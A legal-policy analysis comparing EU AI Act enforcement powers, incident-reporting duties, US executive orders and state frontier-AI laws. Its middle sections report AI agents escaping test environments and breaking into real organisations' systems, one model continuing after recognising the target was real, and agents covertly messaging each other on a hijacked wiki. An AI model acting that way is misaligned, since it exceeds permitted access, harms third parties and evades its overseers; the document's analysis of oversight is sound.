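The AI Act gives little detail about what access means beyond software interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

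Under this regulation, the Commission can demand as much access as the provider gives its own employees. That can include the weights, the source code, the machines that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission must specify the access it wants and choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

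This kind of access addresses the weakness in the code of practice, which leaves most of the testing to the companies. A provider might report, for example, that its safeguards keep novices from getting help with biological weapons. The AI Office could use an ordinary customer's account to check whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests. If it had the weights, it could also train the model further to remove the refusals, then test what information it can provide. If the provider's testers had used weak prompts or easy questions, the AI Office's results would probably differ from theirs.

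The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the testers' questions could train the model to do well on them, and would learn which risks the Commission was worried about. Because the provider controls the servers, it might still find a way to cheat unless the Commission tested a copy of the weights on its own machines.

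The Commission can hire independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

A very strict reading of this test would cause trouble because few organisations know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and several of them learned by working with the companies that make them. Under the regulation, the Commission takes such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission can choose experts through a public call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should save time in an urgent case.

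### Making a provider act

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a dangerous model reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine, so these requests are orders in practice.

The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, which is much more drastic. A provider could argue, and a court would probably agree, that every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate" and that withdrawing a model is not necessary if a filter would solve the problem.

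The more likely outcome is a deal. During a structured dialogue, a provider can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. The company in the earlier bioweapons example might promise to add a filter and repeat its study. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also have found a breach of the Act *prima facie*, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation. Danger alone is not enough, although a provider that launched an obviously dangerous model without adequate safeguards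 would probably breach Article 55.

This is the closest either system comes to a power to stop a release. But even companies that follow the code normally submit test results on release day, which is too late to prevent the launch. The AI Office could act beforehand only if it had asked for results early or someone had warned it.

A provider would also have a decent argument that the emergency power is unlawful. The AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, but under EU law an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the legislation it implements. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale, so the regulation only describes how to do this quickly. That answer seems right for a model the Commission could have restricted anyway, but it is less convincing where the Commission skips the hearing a provider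 would otherwise get.

### Secrets, hearings and the courts

Outside emergencies, a provider gets several chances to defend itself. If it faces a measure such as the withdrawal of its model, Article 94 gives it the rights in an older EU law on product safety checks (recital reproduced in Springlex, 2024). That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts.

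Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply is limited to 50 pages in at least 12-point type, but evidence can go in annexes. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how to test a frontier model, but the provider can ask for an extension and will usually have been dealing with the AI Office for months already.

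The provider then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Because the full file may contain a competitor's security plans or test results, the European Commission generally shows the unredacted version only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance, and they may not pass its contents on to the provider.

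Companies must do more to keep information confidential in these proceedings than they did at BIS. The Commission must protect business secrets, but it can require a company to identify them, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object.

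Companies can challenge every Commission decision under the Act before the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not normally suspend a decision, so a provider told to withdraw a model would have to comply while the case was pending, unless a judge ordered a suspension. The American government, by contrast, needed a court order even to force a company to answer a questionnaire.

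The Commission can also impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A company could therefore still have to pay a fine after its model is obsolete.

### Whether the AI Office will use its powers

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff across five units. Only one unit was devoted to AI safety, and the office's other work included research, innovation and robotics. A leading AI company can put more than 140 people on a single model. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added to the office's workload. According to Marcelin, the office would also have supervised AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

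The implementing regulation makes the shortage less serious by letting the Commission bring in outside experts and requiring providers to supply access fast enough for the tests. Because there are few upper-tier providers, the office could also concentrate on one or two evaluations a year. It would still need enough specialists of its own to know what to ask for and to notice when a company's answer made no sense.

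Political pressure is probably the bigger obstacle. The officials who enforce the AI Act work for the same Commission that negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with that law, from entering the country. The Commission was willing to fine a prominent American company, but the entry ban may make officials more hesitant to do so again.

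The EU has also faced pressure from European companies. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked it to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, as did the enforcement powers a year later. Keeping to those dates is the best evidence so far that the Commission takes Chapter V seriously.

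Since then the AI Office has moved cautiously. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if they fail. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information and was reportedly preparing investigations, but it had announced no fines under Article 101. The absence of fines after four months does not show weak enforcement, since EU competition cases often take years.

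The Commission will probably be more willing to fine a company for hiding information than to remove a leading model from the market. A false answer is easy to prove, and a fine for it harms only the company. Removing a model would also cut off the European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission would want very strong evidence. It is unlikely to have that evidence until it has used its right to employee-level access.

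## Incident duties tested by the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack real organisations. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's first statement and three days after Anthropic's.

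### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its infrastructure. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

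On 20 July, OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking a test of hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced and had gone to Hugging Face to find the answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

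OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access.

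In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the target was real and carried on. In a different incident, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

### Whether a break-in is a serious incident

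The AI Act does not make providers report every malfunction. Under Article 3(49), in the copy archived by AGORA, an incident involving an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

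Neither company reported any injuries. The critical infrastructure criterion almost certainly does not apply either, because it requires irreversible disruption and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

Fundamental rights are a more promising route, because the protection of personal data is one in the EU. If the database in Anthropic's worst case held Europeans' names and addresses, taking them could well have broken data protection law. Anthropic has not said what the rows contained or where the organisation was based.

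The Act sets no minimum sum for serious harm to property and does not explain how "property" applies to data. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but its security team can need weeks to find out everything an intruder touched. On the public facts, Hugging Face's losses might count as serious harm to property, but a stronger claim would be hard to support.

The definition depends on damage, but these events were alarming because of how the agents behaved. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to exchange messages with one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, but OpenAI still filed an incident report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

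OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems", when the Commission answered questions about it in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be.

A cautious company has good reason to report when in doubt, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's article *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But it would be better if the duty did not depend on the company's caution. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticised US state laws for requiring companies to report an incident only after they have established contested facts about it, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts. The same criticism applies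 to Article 3(49), but less strongly because its list of harms is broader.

### How quickly a provider has to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

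| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

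The five-day deadline fits the break-ins best. The Act's own list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that a hack with no serious consequences is not a serious incident and that no deadline applies. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and its drafters presumably listed such breaches separately because they considered them serious in themselves.

On that basis, OpenAI's first report was due on 25 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so its report was due on 29 July, the day before it disclosed them publicly.

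Both companies seem to have told the Commission roughly on time. An unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI was well within the five days and Anthropic was at most a day late. It is unclear from the official's words whether those first contacts were formal reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

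A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident has no effect until the company learns of it. Anthropic learned in July of break-ins that went back to April. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents get forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. The code tries to limit this problem by requiring signatories to monitor media reports and incident databases and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what had happened to the German wiki.

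### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. The Act's definitions of a provider and a general-purpose model support this defence, because both depend on placing a model on the market.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters concluded that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He called the gap structural, since companies do their most demanding tests before launch. His argument is strong for the research model that caused most of the damage.

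Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions" fits the Hugging Face break-in badly. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers after escaping from a test that was supposed to stay inside the company, not as part of such a trial.

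GPT-5.6 Sol is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on sale there in mid-July, OpenAI cannot use the exclusion for the model's part in the break-in. Reducing the model's refusals for a test probably does not make it a new model, since the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same one even after its provider trains it further.

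The dispute would then be about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role led to serious harm. Herbosch (2026), a member of the AI Office's scientific panel, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Its incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, but the company has not given the date of each run or said which models were on the European market at the time. Its position could differ for each of the three organisations.

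The Commission has suggested another reason the exclusion might not apply. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. One of the Act's recitals partly supports this reading, because its exemption for purely internal uses does not cover systemic-risk models.

A recital cannot override an article, though. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", and testing an unreleased model's hacking ability is hard to fit within that definition. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI had also used the model to build its products.

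Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act needs updating if the exclusion is that broad. On the narrower point, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute replied that an experimental agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole". That is a good reason to amend Article 2(8), but a weaker argument about what its current wording means.

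### A failure to assess the risk

The Commission may be able to establish a breach of Article 55 without showing that anyone failed to report an incident. The article also requires OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell systemic-risk models, to assess and reduce risks from developing those models and to secure the models and their infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

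OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market and tested the model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards, on infrastructure where staff had already seen agents get forbidden internet access. The Commission might argue that the company should therefore have foreseen that the agents might attack an outsider, and that the break-in is evidence that it did not assess this risk properly. The Commission could make this case without proving any of the harms in Article 3(49), because a provider can neglect a risk that happens to do little damage.

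A company could reply that Article 2(8) exempts pre-market research from the whole Act, including the duty to assess risks. This argument is fairly strong for a model that never leaves the laboratory, but not for one that customers can already buy.

The duties already applied at the time of the break-ins, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, so a company could object to being fined for what it did before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

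Overall, the Commission has a decent case against OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol and a weak one over the research model.

### What the AI Office has asked for

Press reports date the AI Office's requests for information to both August and October, most likely because there were two rounds.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler records. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, had received questions about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. She said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, which probably explains MLex's figure of more than 30 recipients.

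On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. According to the Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Bloomberg's sources said the October requests asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

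The Commission has not published either set of questions. In speeches in October, Virkkunen described the "first requests" in terms that also fit the August requests, so some articles may have treated the two rounds as one.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". By 6 December it had not announced any formal proceedings.

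Even if the Commission wins, using its power to have the model withdrawn from the market would achieve nothing, because it is a research model that was never on sale. OpenAI says it has already deactivated and encrypted the model. A fine or a binding promise to run safer tests would be more useful.

### The same summer under the order

If Trump had left the order in force and BIS had finished its draft rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no duty to report an incident as such. After discovering that their agents had hacked a third party, they could have waited for BIS to ask before reporting it.

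Executive Order 14110 covered models still in development, so nobody would have needed to argue about what counts as placing a model on the market. The order would have covered OpenAI's research model if it was large enough, which seems likely. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not published its training compute.

BIS could have learned of the break-ins from the companies' red-team results. The order's list of subjects included discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which both companies were testing. Its definition of red-teaming also covered the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which surely include an agent leaving the test to attack someone else. But a company might still have reported only the test scores.

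The draft rule was more direct because it let BIS ask about a model's safety and reliability and about risks to national security. BIS could have asked a company whether its agents had broken into anything, but the answer would have come late.

OpenAI would have sent a quarterly notice on 15 July, before it knew about the Hugging Face break-in. If BIS had sent its questions 13 days later, as in the earlier example of the Californian company, it could have asked about the break-in, which was public by then. OpenAI would have had until 27 August to answer, a day after it actually published its technical report. Anthropic's incidents became public on 30 July, too late for that round, so BIS would have had to ask about them after the October notice.

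| Incident | First report due under the code | Answer due under BIS's draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 25 July | 27 August |
| Anthropic and three organisations | 29 July | 27 November |

BIS could have moved faster by sending a separate survey under its older regulations and setting its own deadline, but it would still have had to learn of the incident from another source first.

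OpenAI's answers might have been useful even if they came late. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still did not know after the company's first statement, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen warning signs. BIS could have compelled OpenAI to answer all these questions, and the company could have been franker in a confidential reply than in a public one.

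But BIS could have done little with what it learned. It could have pressed the companies privately and probably shared their answers with other agencies. It could not have fined either company for the break-ins, or made it stop its tests or repair its test environment.

In the summer of 2026, long after the order was revoked, Arnold and Llerena concluded that even the newer state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. They also pointed out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. If the United States signed one, it could learn about American companies' incidents from the Commission.

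## What the United States did after the order was revoked

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in one line of Executive Order 14148, the 59th of its 78 items. The revocation ended the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, but left in place the statutes that the instruction relied on, which a president cannot repeal.

Executive Order 14148 also required two White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked documents, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The review covered BIS's survey and unfinished rule.

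After the revocation, BIS could still survey companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and the president kept the emergency powers Biden had relied on for the planned rules about cloud providers' foreign customers. The emergency powers depend on a national emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama declared in 2015. In March 2025, the White House told the House of Representatives that the emergency "remains in effect".

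The survey power is less secure. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records that the Defense Production Act lapsed from October to November 2025 and was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act in its August draft of a stopgap funding law, alongside several programmes that the draft extended to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September. If the Act received the same date as those programmes, it will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

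### From deregulation to Executive Order 14409

For 16 months after the revocation, the federal government did not replace the reporting duty. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the administration's general approach in this period as deregulatory and "hands-off".

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the administration's change of direction to Mythos and the coming midterm elections. Nearly twice as many voters had negative views of AI as positive ones, and a group of Trump's supporters, led by Steve Bannon, wanted him to vet AI models.

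An earlier draft of the new order would have given the government 90 days with each new model. Trump put off signing it in May after companies complained of overregulation, and the final version gave the government 30 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reports.

He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it is about protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers who use AI. Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access.

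The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Under the order, the government can get a model up to 30 days before its planned release to the other trusted partners, not 30 days before public release, as many summaries say. If a company gave those partners a model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it up to 44 days before the public did.

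Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to a commentary in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a supporting statute, and the order does not invoke one.

### The two orders point by point

| | Section 4.2(a), 2023 | Section 3, 2026 |
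|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Initially those above 10²⁶ operations, with a lower figure for biology | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security, weights and test results | Access to the model |
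| When | During development, on a continuing basis | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not covered |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar, but describes a shift from AI safety towards security. That description is fair, but the shift can leave out some dangerous models. A model that was bad at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would have met the 2023 definition, yet it would not reach a threshold that measures only hacking.

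The government gets more than it did before in one respect, because officials with access to the model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. A developer can refuse them that access, whereas the European Commission can compel it.

A benchmark can also identify small, efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Keeping its questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score well or badly on them.

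But a developer cannot predict its model's score on a test it has never seen the way it can predict training compute. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues for a compromise. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without publishing the test.

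Administration officials finished the framework in early August and went through it with selected companies, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still not public in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer has not published the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

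The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers can't withdraw weights once they are published, so review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Neither the reporting duties in Biden's order nor the AI Act's upper-tier duties exempted open models.

Staffing may also be a problem. The German Marshall Fund estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has 20 to 30 full-time employees. The federal agency for civilian cybersecurity had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200. Thirty days is a short time for teams of that size to examine a frontier model, especially if two companies submit models in the same month.

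### Commerce takes two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the version for general use, with more safeguards, and Mythos was for selected customers.

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure it complied.

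According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said that the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

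Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence. But one of the company's arguments does not depend on who was right about this jailbreak. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak is enough reason to recall a model, the government could recall any frontier model.

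The government lifted the export controls in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that an export licence was "no longer required" for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

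Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The first promise partly continued what Anthropic was already doing, since it had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch.

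BIS, which had sent out Biden's survey, also sent the letter of 12 June. The Defense Production Act had let it demand only information, but under export-control law it got two models withdrawn in an evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

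Two weeks after the letter, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers, although it had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that it was limiting the release "at their request".

OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration's reported reason was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model.

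On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch. Eight days later, Hugging Face announced the break-in that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in. Vetting OpenAI's customers could not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests at the time. A duty to assess the risks of development, like the one in Article 55 of the AI Act, is at least aimed at that problem.

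### Whether this is licensing

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his Lawfare article and argued the point at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step creates a licensing regime, but the steps together do. The administration decides which models need review, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Companies that refuse do so knowing what happened to Anthropic.

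People on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, spoke of an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

The administration denies that it licenses models. It can cite the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says companies such as OpenAI were already giving trusted defenders early access to their models. On this view, the order only makes an existing practice more regular.

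Conner saw a "stark contradiction" between the disclaimer and the action against Anthropic. The two do conflict politically, but probably not legally, because the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises and Commerce was using a different power. Section 5 of the order also preserves the authority that other laws give to agencies. The disclaimer therefore protects companies much less than it appears to. On the day of signing, WilmerHale told clients that developers kept control over when they released a model. This was accurate about the order, but it was out of date ten days later.

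For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed a government export licence to offer Fable to a customer in Paris, a requirement that Lutnick's letter ended. Commerce imposed the requirement after the launch, so it worked more like a product recall than an approval system. OpenAI's case is closer to what people normally mean by licensing, because OpenAI did not launch broadly until officials agreed.

The critics are right about June. It is harder to say whether a standing system has existed since August, because the framework is secret and two cases in one month are little evidence. Outsiders could not tell a voluntary scheme that companies were happy to join from one they are afraid to leave.

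The secrecy also allows abuses that nobody could detect. For example, Conner says, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the Democrats. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he wants Congress to write the rules, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe models, as long as the process is statutory, transparent and fair.

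The Commission's power to restrict a model under the AI Act is fairly close to what they describe, with a detailed procedure that includes published conditions, rights for the provider and court review. The Commission had not publicly used this power by early December 2026, whereas the United States had taken a leading model off the market without an AI statute.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

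Binding rules written specifically for frontier developers now come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the same threshold as the order's. But it also adds fine-tuning and later training to the total, which is closer to the European method. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that neither the order nor the AI Act uses.

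A developer above both limits must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It covers much the same risks as the order: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. These count as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover discrimination or disinformation, which the EU gives as examples of systemic risk.

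Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York also sets its thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The payments-industry publication The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened its register of large developers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

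Illinois follows a similar model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The nearest European equivalent is the testing by outside evaluators in the voluntary code of practice.

The state laws take their compute threshold and their focus on extreme dangers from the executive order, but most of their mechanisms resemble the EU's. They impose duties on companies directly, rather than through an agency survey, and require companies to manage their risks as well as describe them. They also require incident reports, which the order did not. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the five days the EU's code of practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

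The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet narrow definitions. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why Arnold and Llerena doubted that state law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

The penalties are also small by European standards. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the Commission can fine it up to 3%. A state fine would harm the company mainly through bad publicity.

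### Attempts to override the states

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach. The law firm Lathrop GPM treats the June 2026 order as building on the December order.

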